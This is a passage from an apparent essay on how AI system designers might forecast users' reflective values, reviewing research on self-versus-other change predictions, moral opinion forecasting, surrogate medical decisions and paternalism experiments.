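According to SciTechDaily, the psychologist Leaf Van Boven thinks people who expect to stay the same do not believe this about others. Renoult, Kopp and colleagues found in *You'll change more than I will* that this is partly right. They asked 134 students, averaging 19 years old, how much they liked 12 things associated with young people, such as adventure vacations, and 12 associated with old people, such as jazz and bridge. The students answered for themselves now and at 70, for a typical student of their age and sex now and at 70, and for a typical 70-year-old today.

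| Average liking, from 1 to 7 | "Young" things | "Old" things |
|---|---|---|
| Self now | 4.88 | 3.81 |
| Self at 70 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Peer now | 5.56 | 3.58 |
| Peer at 70 | 3.31 | 4.86 |
| A 70-year-old today | 2.57 | 5.40 |

The students expected a peer's liking for "young" things to fall by 2.25 points and their own to fall by 1.54. They predicted that the peer would move about three-quarters of the way toward today's 70-year-olds in liking for "young" things and 70% of the way for "old" ones. For themselves, they predicted 67% and 45%.

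Nobody knows yet whether the students' forecasts were wrong. The comparison uses the students' own ideas about 70-year-olds, which may be stereotypes, and people who grew up with adventure vacations may go on liking them. Renoult and colleagues argue that students who expected generations to differ in this way would have predicted lower ratings for everything, because future old people would like things that don't exist yet. That seems doubtful, since people can like new pastimes without liking the old ones less.

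The difference between self and peer does not depend on that comparison, and designers may show it too. A designer who thinks her own values will change less than other people's may regard her view of the rule as settled and a user's objection as a stage he will get past. She could make this mistake while also underestimating how much both of them will change.

### The curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of informed people to overestimate how much of what they know others also know. It is more relevant to forecasting considered values than the projection of hunger or tiredness is, because most idealization procedures involve learning. The designer has usually already read the research and heard the arguments that the procedure would give to users, so she has to imagine encountering this material for the first time.

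Economists also call this tendency information projection, and Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch considered whether it could explain their results. Tired predictors may have learned from working that counting symbols was worse than it first seemed, and then assumed that fresh workers knew this too. The authors think this could be part of the explanation but not all of it. Fresh predictors also made large errors, though they had no extra knowledge to project. Fresh workers' predictions of their own later willingness to work were also close to what other tired workers chose, so they seem to have had little left to learn about the job.

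In forecasts of considered values, the curse of knowledge can cause two different errors. Suppose research shows that heavy users of companion apps often see less of their friends. Only 30% of users know about it, but the designer assumes that 80% do. Support for the chat-assistant rule is 70% among those who know and 40% among those who don't. (All these numbers are invented.)

- Present support is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49%.
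- The designer's estimate of it is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64%.

If the briefing makes everyone respond like those who already knew, support will rise from 49% to 70%. The designer also expects 70%, so her forecast of considered views is correct, even though she overestimated present support by 15 points, at 64%, and therefore expected a rise of 6 points instead of 21.

Her forecast will be wrong if newcomers respond differently to the same research. She may know that the researchers checked whether lonely people were simply more likely to use the apps, and forget that the finding is much less convincing without that detail. Newcomers who don't know about the check might suspect that the researchers confused cause and effect. If only 50% of newcomers support the rule after the briefing, total support will be 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56%, and her forecast will be 14 points too high. She could correct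 her estimate of present support by surveying what users know today, but to find this second error she would have to brief people who had not heard of the research and see how they respond.

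## How accurate forecasts of moral change have been

Researchers have long tracked public opinion on moral questions, and some have published forecasts of how it would change. Their records can be used to check forecasts of future opinion, but not of what people would value after reflection, because opinion also changes for reasons that have little to do with reflection.

One reason is generational replacement. Suppose 30% of older people and 70% of younger people support a policy, and the two groups are equal in size, so overall support is 50%. If the older group makes up only a fifth of the population 20 years later, support will be 62% without anyone having changed their mind. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, distinguish this from a period effect, in which people of every age change their views at about the same time.

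A period effect need not come from reflection either. People may copy a view because it is becoming fashionable, or react to an event, as many Americans did when they changed their opinions of the police after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They may also follow whoever has the power to change the law or shape public debate. The result of a day of briefing could be easier to forecast in this respect, because an election or riot is unlikely to interrupt it.

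### Perceiving past change

Extending a trend into the future requires knowing what the trend has been. In 2022, Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana reported that people have "little idea" how political attitudes have changed. They asked Americans, for example, what share of the public agreed in 1986 and in 2018 that children sometimes need a good, hard spanking. On 49 of 51 questions, participants' estimates of the change differed significantly from the change in the polls. In a blog post about the study, *You're probably wrong about how things have changed* (Experimental History), Mastroianni warned that such mistakes could be self-fulfilling, because people tend to adopt views they think are spreading.

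Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reached a much more favorable conclusion from the same data and two other studies, with 2,236 participants in all. In each study, the correlation across issues between average perceived change and actual change was 0.71 or 0.72. When participants thought opinion had changed, they got the direction right 70% of the time. Over 90% of participants in each study tended to give higher estimates of change for issues on which support had risen more.

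People's estimates of attitude change can correlate strongly with the actual changes and still be mostly wrong. Suppose support on five issues rose by 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and people guessed 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet four of the five guesses are wrong. Correlation is unaffected by errors that stretch, shrink or shift all the estimates together, so a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates were close. Mastroianni and Dana's 49 misses don't show that people were far off either, because in a large sample even a small average error can be statistically significant.

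A simple rule could also produce a high correlation. Support for gay marriage rose and approval of spanking fell, so someone who guessed a 10-point liberal shift on every issue would get both directions right. Suppose half of the questions are worded so that a liberal shift lowers support, and the average liberal shift equals the standard deviation of those liberal shifts. The guesses would then have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the actual changes in support. Vartanova and colleagues argue that people know more than the general direction because they can tell fast changes from slow ones, but the correlation alone can't establish this.

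People underestimated the fastest changes, including the rise in support for gay marriage. They were badly wrong about a few issues, such as gun laws and climate change. Vartanova and colleagues suggest that people who lack clear signs of what others think may guess from what others should think. After many mass shootings, for instance, they might assume that support for gun laws must have grown. No one has tested this explanation, but it resembles naive realism, in which people expect others to draw the right conclusion from the facts.

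### Forecasts by social scientists

Perceiving a past trend is easier than predicting whether it will continue. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments that tested how well social scientists make such predictions. In the first, 86 teams received monthly American data from January 2017 to March 2020 and forecast the year starting in May 2020. In the second, which began six months later, 120 teams made forecasts with newer data. Teams could choose from 12 measures. The measures of racial and gender bias come closest to moral values. The others covered life satisfaction, emotions on social media, support for the two main parties and political polarization.

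The organizers compared the forecasts with those from three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from recent values and adds changes like those seen before) and a straight line through past data. In the first tournament, the social scientists were significantly more accurate than all three methods on only one of the 12 measures, people's stated associations between gender and careers. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, all of racial or gender bias. But their errors on political polarization were about twice as large as those of the straight line.

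Beating all three methods is a demanding test, since nobody knows beforehand which one will do best. The scientists beat the methods' average performance on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second.

In the first tournament, the organizers gave the same data to 802 members of the public. Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public, though they forecast life satisfaction, polarization and the two measures of gender bias significantly better.

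Among the scientists, teams did better if they had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on earlier data. The teams chose their own members and methods, so this doesn't prove that adopting these traits or methods would make a team more accurate. Luck probably mattered too, because only one of the top teams from the first tournament was also among the winners of the second.

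The tournaments covered about a year, most of it during the COVID-19 pandemic. A slow moral trend may be hard to distinguish from monthly noise over such a short period, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts 20 years ahead. They are still a reason not to trust a forecast just because a social scientist made it.

### Predicting change from arguments

Moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed in 2015, offers a reason why opinion might keep moving in one direction for decades. It divides moral arguments into two types. Individualizing arguments appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, while binding arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. The theory then makes four assumptions:

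1. People sometimes hear arguments for opinions they don't hold.
2. Individualizing arguments appeal to almost everyone, but binding arguments appeal only to moral conservatives.
3. People largely agree on which arguments support which opinion. For example, fairness and liberty support accepting gay marriage, while purity and authority support rejecting it.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when an argument is of a type that appeals to them.

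The opinion with more support from individualizing arguments has the "argument advantage" and should spread, faster if the advantage is larger. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) used this idea to explain why opinion on gay rights had changed especially fast.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, describe a model of the process. To see how it works, suppose half of all liberals and half of all conservatives hold the advantaged opinion, and everyone hears one argument from a randomly chosen person. Anyone who hears an argument for the opposite view has a 10% chance of switching, except that liberals who hold the advantaged opinion have only a 4% chance of giving it up. (These percentages are invented.)

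Among 1,000 liberals, 250 opponents of the advantaged opinion hear an argument for it, and 25 adopt it. Another 250 who already hold it hear an argument against it, and 10 give it up, for a net gain of 15 liberals. Among 1,000 conservatives, 25 switch in each direction, so their support doesn't change at first. In the next round, slightly more people argue for the opinion, and conservatives begin to adopt it too. If half of the population is liberal, the opinion gains fewer than one conservative in 1,000 in that round, and more in later rounds as the gap between the groups grows.

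Conservatives therefore follow liberals after a delay. In *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024) conclude that the two groups should first move apart on an issue and then come back together. They report that data on 55 American issues generally fit the theory's predictions.

The assumption about persuasion has mixed support. Earlier experiments on how liberals and conservatives respond to different arguments gave conflicting results. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, found support for the assumption when they gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues.

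To make forecasts from the theory, researchers first measure the argument advantage. They ask participants for their opinion on an issue and show them a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Participants tick the arguments that justify their own opinion, then those they expect the other side to use. If 60% tick a fairness argument for one opinion and 10% tick it for the opposite opinion, the difference is 0.5. The argument advantage is the average of these differences over all the individualizing arguments, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

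The researchers then use past surveys to estimate how fast opinion usually moves for a given argument advantage. They add the predicted change to the log odds of support, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share in favor to the share against. This keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%. For example, adding 0.5 raises support from 60% to 71%, but from 90% to only 94%.

### How the argument forecasts scored

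In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (2022), Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson used this method to forecast American support for 102 moral opinions for every second year from 2020 to 2030. They registered the forecasts before seeing new results from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American opinion. They had also tested the method by using data from earlier years to predict support for 63 opinions in 2018.

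The pandemic delayed the 2020 survey until 2021, so the forecasts were adjusted to that year. The 2021 survey included 60 of the 102 opinions. The table gives the typical error, measured as the root mean squared error.

| Typical error, in percentage points | Argument advantage | Past trend continues | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018, 63 opinions | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2016 to 2018, 63 opinions | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
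| Registered forecast for 2021, 60 opinions | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| The same, without 14 opinions linked to recent events | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

In the researchers' main test, the argument forecasts for 2021 were significantly better than assuming no change, but only by about 0.3 points. They got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for the past trend. They explained just 13% of the variation in how much opinions changed.

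The forecasts were most wrong about free speech for people who advocate a military takeover. The survey ran from December 2020 to May 2021, and many people answered it after a mob attacked the US Capitol in January. The forecasts also did poorly on police violence, the treatment of African Americans and free speech for racists. When Strimling and colleagues excluded these subjects, directional accuracy rose to 76% and the share of variation explained rose to 39%. But they had not planned this analysis in advance, and a forecaster in 2018 couldn't have known which subjects to exclude.

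A change in survey method may have added to the errors. Interviewers had previously visited people, but in 2021 people received a mailed invitation to answer online, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Some of the apparent change in opinion could therefore reflect a change in who chose to answer.

The results for 2010 to 2018 look much better, but they were not true forecasts because nobody had measured argument advantages in 2010. The later debate may have influenced which arguments people associate with each side. If a movement wins public support by presenting its cause as a matter of fairness, people asked afterwards will tick the fairness argument. The 2021 result avoids this problem because the researchers measured the arguments before they saw the outcome.

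The 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues tested the theory more widely, on 33 issues in 94 societies. In the preregistered analyses, the correlation between argument advantage and the direction and speed of change was 0.87 for ten issues from one group of international surveys and 0.54 for 15 issues from another. With all the available data, it was 0.63. Acceptance of homosexuality had a large argument advantage and grew fastest. Over ten years, the ratio of people who found homosexuality justifiable to people who did not nearly doubled.

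Argument advantage was also more strongly related to change in societies where people relied more on individualizing arguments, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers measured the arguments only recently, after these changes had happened, among people in Greece and the United States. They acknowledge that no one has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

The theory clearly failed on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Individualizing arguments strongly favored equal rights, but support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing migration made people worry about its economic and social effects, which their measure of moral arguments doesn't capture. Similarly, a moral argument for letting people form close attachments to an AI assistant might sound stronger when few people have done so than when millions have.

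### Reversals since 2021

Same-sex marriage is a difficult test for the theory, because accepting homosexuality has one of the largest argument advantages. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, but had fallen to 65% by May 2026. Between 2022 and 2026, the share who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% to 62%.

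The forecasters started mainly from 2018, when Gallup (2024) found 67% support for same-sex marriage. The theory implies that support should have risen since then. The forecast had the direction right as of 2022, but by 2026 support was slightly below its 2018 level, though the difference could be sampling error. Gallup's poll is also separate from the survey that the forecasts were about, so this comparison is not a formal score.

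The change among Republicans is harder to reconcile with the theory. Their support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats' support stayed at 87%. In the model, conservatives move toward the advantaged opinion as long as it is more popular among liberals. Party members don't exactly match moral liberals and conservatives, and some people may have joined or left the Republican Party, but an 18-point fall is large.

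Defenders of the theory could reply that it concerns long-term change, which political events can temporarily interrupt. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders opposed diversity programs. That reply would be more convincing if the theory specified how long an interruption can last, because without a limit its defenders could explain away any reversal. The published forecasts for 2030 at least set a date for checking whether the rise has resumed.

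The share of Americans who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable also fell, from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026. The 2025 study did not measure the argument advantage on that question, so the drop is not clear evidence against the theory.

Extending past trends failed too. Charlesworth and colleagues have used data from millions of volunteers who took the Implicit Association Test online, in which people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories. Someone who sorts faster when "gay" shares a key with "bad" than when it shares one with "good" receives a score indicating anti-gay bias. In an earlier account of this work, Charlesworth forecast that average anti-gay bias on the test would reach zero between 2025 and 2045.

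In a forecast based on data from 2007 to 2020, anti-gay bias fell by a further 44% from 2021 to 2024. It actually rose by 9%. Bias also rose on the other six subjects the researchers tracked, including race, age and disability. These percentages can exaggerate the change because anti-gay bias was already low. Its average score was about 0.11 in 2021, and it rose to 0.12 instead of falling to 0.06 as forecast.

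The stated uncertainty was more accurate than the central forecast. In 96% of the months, anti-gay bias was within the range that the researchers had given a 95% chance. Forecasts from the same method had also been accurate for 2016 to 2020. A designer who welcomed the trend and looked only at those earlier forecasts could easily have become too confident that it would continue, and belief in a favorable future would have made this more likely.

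Bias about race and sexuality rose fastest among young people, who had led its earlier decline. Implicit anti-gay bias rose from 0.02 to 0.07 among younger respondents but barely changed among older ones, from 0.26 to 0.27. Younger people were still much less biased, so generational replacement could continue to reduce the average. But their views at one time were a poor guide to their views even four years later.

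Charlesworth and colleagues adjusted for changes in the volunteers' age, politics and other characteristics, but the volunteers still don't represent the whole population. The researchers suspect that the pandemic, economic insecurity, political hostility and leaders' rhetoric combined to cause the reversal, though they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Scores on a reaction-time test are also a poor measure of considered values, since people may reject the associations it detects when they reflect on them.

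### Using a trend to estimate considered values

The record gives forecasters some reason to predict the direction of change on issues where one side has a large argument advantage and opinion has moved steadily for years. They have much less reason to be confident about the size or timing of the change. They should also allow for a reversal, even after opinion has moved the same way for 25 years.

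A later view is not necessarily a better one. Suppose a designer had concluded in 2022 that reflection was leading Republicans to accept same-sex marriage. By 2026, after their support had fallen, she would have to say either that further reflection had changed their minds back or that reflection explained the rise in support but not the fall. The second explanation could be right, but she would need evidence for it other than her approval of the rise.

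Moral argument theory does not supply that evidence, even though people in the theory change their minds because of arguments. They are more likely to accept the types of argument that appeal to them, and they need not check facts or compare the two sides. They also hear the more popular side more often, which an organizer of balanced discussion would try to prevent.

In the earlier model with invented numbers, everyone ends up holding the advantaged opinion if the process runs long enough, because each convert becomes another person who argues for it. If an organizer instead made sure that people always heard equal numbers of arguments for each side, and the chances of switching stayed the same, liberals would settle at 71% support, where as many people adopt the opinion as give it up (29 × 10% ≈ 71 × 4%). Conservatives would settle at 50%. So even if the theory is entirely correct about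 society, it would be a mistake to use its long-run forecast to predict what people would think after balanced discussion.

Survey evidence on discussion also gives little reason to treat the two as the same. Eriksson et al. (2022) found that liberals who discussed politics more often tended to have more liberal moral opinions, but that discussion made little systematic difference among conservatives. People choose whom to talk to and how often, so the finding can't show how balanced discussion would affect either group.

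The theory may also not help much with the chat-assistant rule. Supporters can appeal to caring for vulnerable people, and opponents can appeal to letting people live as they choose. Both are individualizing arguments, so neither side may have much of an advantage. The designer could measure the advantage with the researchers' questionnaire, but if it were close to zero, the theory would give her no reason to expect opinion to move either way.

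## How accurately surrogates, choice architects and alignment researchers predict others

When trends and theories give no clear answer, a designer has to rely on her own judgment of what other people want. Relatives do the same when doctors ask what an unconscious patient would choose, and so do officials who decide which loans the public may take out. Researchers have compared some of these judgments with what the other people said or chose.

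### Relatives predicting a patient's wishes

When patients can no longer decide about treatment and have not named anyone to decide for them, most US states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. Surrogates are supposed to make the decision the patient would have made if able, a rule called substituted judgment. Following this rule requires something close to a forecast of the patient's considered values, but the idealization procedure restores the patient's ability to decide and changes little else.

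Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) point out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that nobody can find out what patients want once they are incapacitated. Researchers instead describe a situation to people who can still answer, such as a coma from which recovery is unlikely, and ask whether they would want doctors to restart their heart. The surrogate separately predicts the answer. These studies measure how well surrogates predict people's present views about an imagined future, which those people may have thought about only briefly.

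*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' preferences 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median accuracy of 71% in studies that included dementia, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%.

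Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much patients' wishes vary. A later study with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about imagined strokes. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so assuming that everyone did would have been right 97.5% of the time.

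The study corrected for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the agreement between two sets of answers with the agreement expected by chance. Surrogates also predicted "yes" for 195 patients. If they had distributed those predictions at random, they would have agreed with the patients in 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of cases. Kappa is the improvement they achieved over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

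(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18

Surrogates were right 87% of the time about whether the patient would prefer a procedure to remove the clot, but assuming that every patient would refuse it would have been right 90.5% of the time. In a wider set of scenarios, Shalowitz and colleagues found that a simple rule based on what most Americans want was as accurate as surrogates (78.5% against 78.4%). In these cases, knowing a patient well evidently added little to knowing what people generally want. Likewise, a designer may learn less about the next user from long interviews with a few users than from an ordinary survey.

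A 2009 study included in the review by Clayton and colleagues asked 267 pairs of patients and surrogates about the patients' values instead of treatments. Surrogates generally knew which values mattered to the patient but significantly underestimated how much 16 of the 24 mattered. A designer could make the same mistake by correctly including users' privacy and independence in a value target but giving them too little weight.

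### Surrogates' own wishes

Some of surrogates' mistakes come from projection. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) used data on 2,750 couples and found that people were wrong about their spouse's wishes 13% of the time when the imagined illness involved cognitive impairment and 26% of the time when it involved physical pain. They tended to attribute their own preferences to their spouse, whether or not the couple had discussed the subject.

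Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at cases where surrogates wrongly predicted a seriously ill patient's wishes. The prediction matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient in 62.5% of the 144 wrong predictions about resuscitation and in 88.4% of the 294 wrong predictions about whether to extend life or relieve pain. What surrogates want for a patient can differ from what they would want for themselves.

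These figures suggest where the mistakes came from, but they don't show that projection made surrogates less accurate overall. Suppose 80 of 100 surrogates want what their patient wants, and all 100 report their own wish. All 20 mistakes will match the surrogate's wish, but the group will be right 80% of the time, which is better than most surrogates in the reviews. To find out whether projection reduces accuracy, researchers also have to look at the correct predictions and ask what else the surrogates could have relied on.

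Surrogates often overestimate how well they know patients' preferences. Medical Xpress (2018) reported a study in which 349 patients aged 55 and over rated three states of health, such as severe disability that would leave them bedbound, as acceptable or unacceptable. Of their surrogates, 75% were extremely confident that they knew the patient's preferences, but only 21% did. If knowing the patient's preferences meant being right about all three states, the test was demanding. Someone with a 60% chance of being right about each would pass only 0.6³ = 22% of the time. But the surrogates would still be far too confident.

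Talking to the patient may increase surrogates' confidence more than their accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, says earlier research suggests that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But in a 1998 study of 300 pairs that Clayton and colleagues describe, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail about end-of-life care. Perhaps a vague conversation leaves people thinking they understand each other, while a detailed one corrects some of their mistakes. Families who talk in detail may also differ from others in ways that make prediction easier.

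Surrogates don't always choose what they think the patient would choose, so their decisions are an unreliable guide to their predictions. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* notes that people expect others to take about the same risks as they would, but take fewer risks when choosing for others than for themselves.

The same caution applies to a survey experiment, *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, in which Americans recommended treatment for fictional patients. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, a summary of the research, gives the results for patients who had left no instructions:

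| Share who recommended life-extending care | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who wanted comfort care for themselves | 11% | 49% |
| Respondents who wanted their own life extended despite disability | 51% | 92% |

In both cases, respondents' answers differed by about 40 points depending on their own wishes. Some may have been guessing what the patient wanted, and others recommending what they thought was best. Written rules for AI systems can also leave it unclear whether to predict what a person wants or recommend what is best.

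### Choosing what others may choose

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, designed an experiment that helps separate these possibilities. They recruited 303 people in Cologne as choice architects, who decide which options another person may choose from. Each architect saw menus for a "chooser" who would come to the laboratory later. A typical menu offered:

- nothing today and €15 in six months
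- €2 today and €12 in six months
- €4 today and €2 in six months

The architects could withhold any of the three options as long as they left at least one. They could also write the chooser a message or mark an option as one they advised against, so they did not need to remove an option to express an opinion. Their own pay did not depend on what the chooser received. The chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available and received the highest-ranked available one, so removing an option could not spare him temptation.

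The architects also estimated, with money at stake, how people would choose from the full menu. The architects came from the same population as the choosers, so the researchers checked these estimates against what the architects had chosen for themselves.

| Option | How often architects withheld it | Share they expected to choose it | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | 5% | 56% | 78% |
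| Middle | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Least patient | 33% | 19% | 8% |

On average, the architects greatly underestimated other people's patience. Ambuehl and colleagues warn that people tend to spread such estimates too evenly across the options, which could explain much of the error. Whatever the cause, a designer who made this error would write a rule to protect users from a choice that few of them wanted to make.

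About 45% of the architects imposed a minimum level of patience on at least one menu, and 38% never removed anything. When architects restricted a menu, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser in 65% of cases and worse in about a quarter. Most of them seem to have meant to help. In a separate condition, only the chooser knew the exchange rate that determined the value of each option, so architects had no reason to disapprove of the chooser's preferences. There, they restricted the menu and called this helpful in 12% of cases, down from 26%. If they had simply enjoyed having control, this share should have stayed about the same.

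The choice architects seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, rather than mainly trying to protect choosers from the temptation of immediate money. When the researchers delayed every payment by a week, architects chose more patiently for themselves and expected choosers to be more patient too, but they restricted the menus at least as much as before.

### Projecting ideals or projecting mistakes

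A choice architect who sees someone choose impatiently may or may not think he is making a mistake. Suppose she rates patience from 0 to 10 and expects him to act at level 5. She may think 5 is right for him, or that 8 is right and he falls short by 3. His behavior is the same either way, so she can't tell from it which view is right. Similarly, if a user talks to an AI assistant all evening, its designer can't tell from the hours alone whether he would endorse them on reflection.

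Ambuehl and colleagues tested two ways choice architects might use their own experience to fill this gap. If they project their mistakes, they assume that other people fail in the ways they do, so someone who drinks more than she would like would want to limit other people's drinking. If they project their ideals, they act as if others share their aims, or ought to, so light drinkers would be the ones who favor limits.

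A choice architect who is patient about money probably has patient ideals and makes few impatient mistakes. If she projects her mistakes onto others, she should expect them to make few too and leave them free to choose, but if she projects her ideals, she should restrict their choices.

The results supported the projection of ideals. Among architects who had restricted at least one menu, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less today than the least patient did, when the average limit was about €3. The researchers had measured the architects' patience online three to six days earlier, using different kinds of choices, so that a wish to seem consistent would not create a link between the architects' patience and the limits they set.

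The researchers also had every architect pick a single option for the chooser. The most patient architects then gave him about €1.60 less today than the least patient did. The gap was similar when the researchers included people who never removed an option. They had the same tendency to think their own preferences were good for the chooser, but didn't impose them when they could let him choose.

Opinions about real policies followed the same pattern. The participants lived in Germany and were asked about taxes in Switzerland, which they would not have to pay. Frequent binge drinkers were less likely to support a higher alcohol tax, and smokers were less likely to support a higher tobacco tax. If people had mainly projected their own struggles with drinking or smoking, these groups should have been more supportive.

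These findings show that architects' ideals influence what they do to others, but not necessarily that architects forecast badly. An architect may know that a chooser will never come to value patience and still think he should. The researchers' definition covers both this architect and one who believes the chooser already shares her ideals, but only the second is making a prediction that could be wrong.

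The architects' predictions of what people would choose were skewed toward their own preferences, a false consensus effect. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.30 more today, on average, than the most patient architects did, although both were predicting the same people. This bias made some of the restrictions harsher than the architects intended. Patient and impatient architects both expected their limits to affect about 10% of choosers, but patient architects set stricter limits without realizing how many people would want the options they had removed. In the most patient quarter of those who restricted menus, 29.5% underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9% in the least patient quarter. Most architects overestimated the number, which fits their low opinion of other people's patience.

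The architects did take account of what choosers said about themselves. In one condition, they knew whether the chooser had described himself as patient or impatient, and whether he was happy with this or often regretted his decisions. They allowed impatient people who had regrets to take about €0.31 less today than impatient people who were content. Regret is some evidence of what a person values on reflection, so the architects based their decisions partly on relevant information. However, they still refused to allow very impatient choices, and the information did not reduce the influence of their own ideals.

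### When architects know what an informed person would choose

If architects restrict choices because they think people would choose differently with more information, they should stop once people have the information. The economist Max Grossmann tested this in *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024). In the experiment, choosers decide between a sure amount of money and a lottery. The architects know the lottery's odds, but the choosers may not. Architects can let the chooser decide or impose one of the options.

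The 300 architects in the first experiment intervened less often when choosers saw more sample draws from the lottery. In the second experiment, which had 600 architects, 22% intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds and about 8% when he knew them exactly. The chooser's ignorance was therefore an important reason for intervening. A designer might likewise override users' present views because she thinks they lack the facts.

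Another part of the second experiment comes closer to considered values. The chooser did not know the odds, and the idealization procedure was to tell him. The architect already knew which option the chooser would then prefer, so an architect who wanted to give him that option could do so without having to forecast his preference.

Of the 600 architects, 188 imposed an option. They were 25 percentage points more likely to impose the sure amount when the chooser would have preferred it. Their own preference for the sure amount added an estimated 13 points, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the architects' own preferences had no influence, or as much as the chooser's.

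Some choice architects imposed an option that neither they nor the chooser preferred. When both preferred the sure amount, 43 of 54 interveners imposed it, but when both preferred the lottery, only 12 of 23 imposed the lottery. The numbers are small, but the difference was statistically significant. Grossmann suggests that a sure amount may seem easier to justify because nobody will regret losing a gamble. A company could similarly choose a bland rule that it expects few users to endorse but that nobody can blame it for.

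The architects also estimated how many people would prefer the sure amount if they knew the odds, which is a forecast of preferences after a stated, though minimal, process. Those who preferred the sure amount themselves gave an average estimate of 76%, and those who preferred the lottery gave 60%. By Dawes's calculation, a gap of about 16 points would be reasonable if everything else they knew was worth about three randomly chosen answers. More worryingly, these estimates had little influence on what architects imposed in the ordinary case, where they did not know the chooser's preference. The architects' own preferences predicted what they imposed much more strongly.

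### Whether time to think earns more freedom

Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested whether people give others more freedom when those others have longer to think. He described a game with 25 boxes to 2,702 American adults. The chooser may open as many boxes as he likes and receives $20 for each, but he loses everything if he opens the one box that contains a "curveball". Opening *n* boxes earns 20*n*(25 − *n*)/25 dollars on average, which is highest at 12 or 13 boxes.

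The architects said how many boxes the chooser should open and how many they thought the average chooser would open. They could also cap the number he could open. Some were told that the chooser had to decide at once, others that he had to wait a day, and others that he could revise his decision a day later.

Architects expected choosers to open 12.2 boxes on average if they decided at once and 11.1 if they waited a day. But they set almost the same cap in both cases, 17.4 and 17.7 boxes. Letting the chooser revise his decision did not significantly change the cap either. A fourth group of architects could impose the waiting period themselves, and those who did so did not set higher caps. Grossmann proposes that architects used waiting periods to correct moderate mistakes and caps to stop the most extreme choosers.

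The forecasts offer a rare test of whether people expect reflection to lead others to their own view, but the result is ambiguous. Architects expected choosers with more time to come closer to the number the architects considered ideal. Most architects also thought that people took too much risk, so they would have made the same forecast if they had only expected reflection to make people more cautious.

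Architects who favored more risk make it possible to distinguish the two explanations. The figures below come from Grossmann's statistical model, which combines the two conditions that gave choosers extra time.

| Architect's ideal number of boxes | Expected number without extra time | Expected number with extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 16.6 | 15.8 |

Architects whose ideal was 5 boxes expected reflection to bring choosers closer to that number, while those whose ideal was 20 expected it to take choosers further away. In both conditions, architects expected choosers to want about 0.46 more boxes for each extra box they themselves considered ideal, and they relied on their own ideals no more heavily when choosers had time to think.

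This is evidence against a strong form of naive realism, but it may not apply to moral questions. Many people probably already believe that sleeping on a decision makes others more careful with money. They may have no general belief about how reflection changes views on abortion or companionship, so they may rely more on their own opinion there. We can't tell how accurate these forecasts were because only four people played the game, one in each condition.

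The two studies suggest that people give others more freedom when those others have more information, but not when they have more time. The comparison is loose, because the games differed and one study used students while the other surveyed the general public. The chooser in the box game also knew all the rules from the start, so waiting a day gave him no new information. If designers think the same way, they may respect objections from users who have been briefed but dismiss objections that users have only thought about for a long time.

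### Alignment researchers predicting each other

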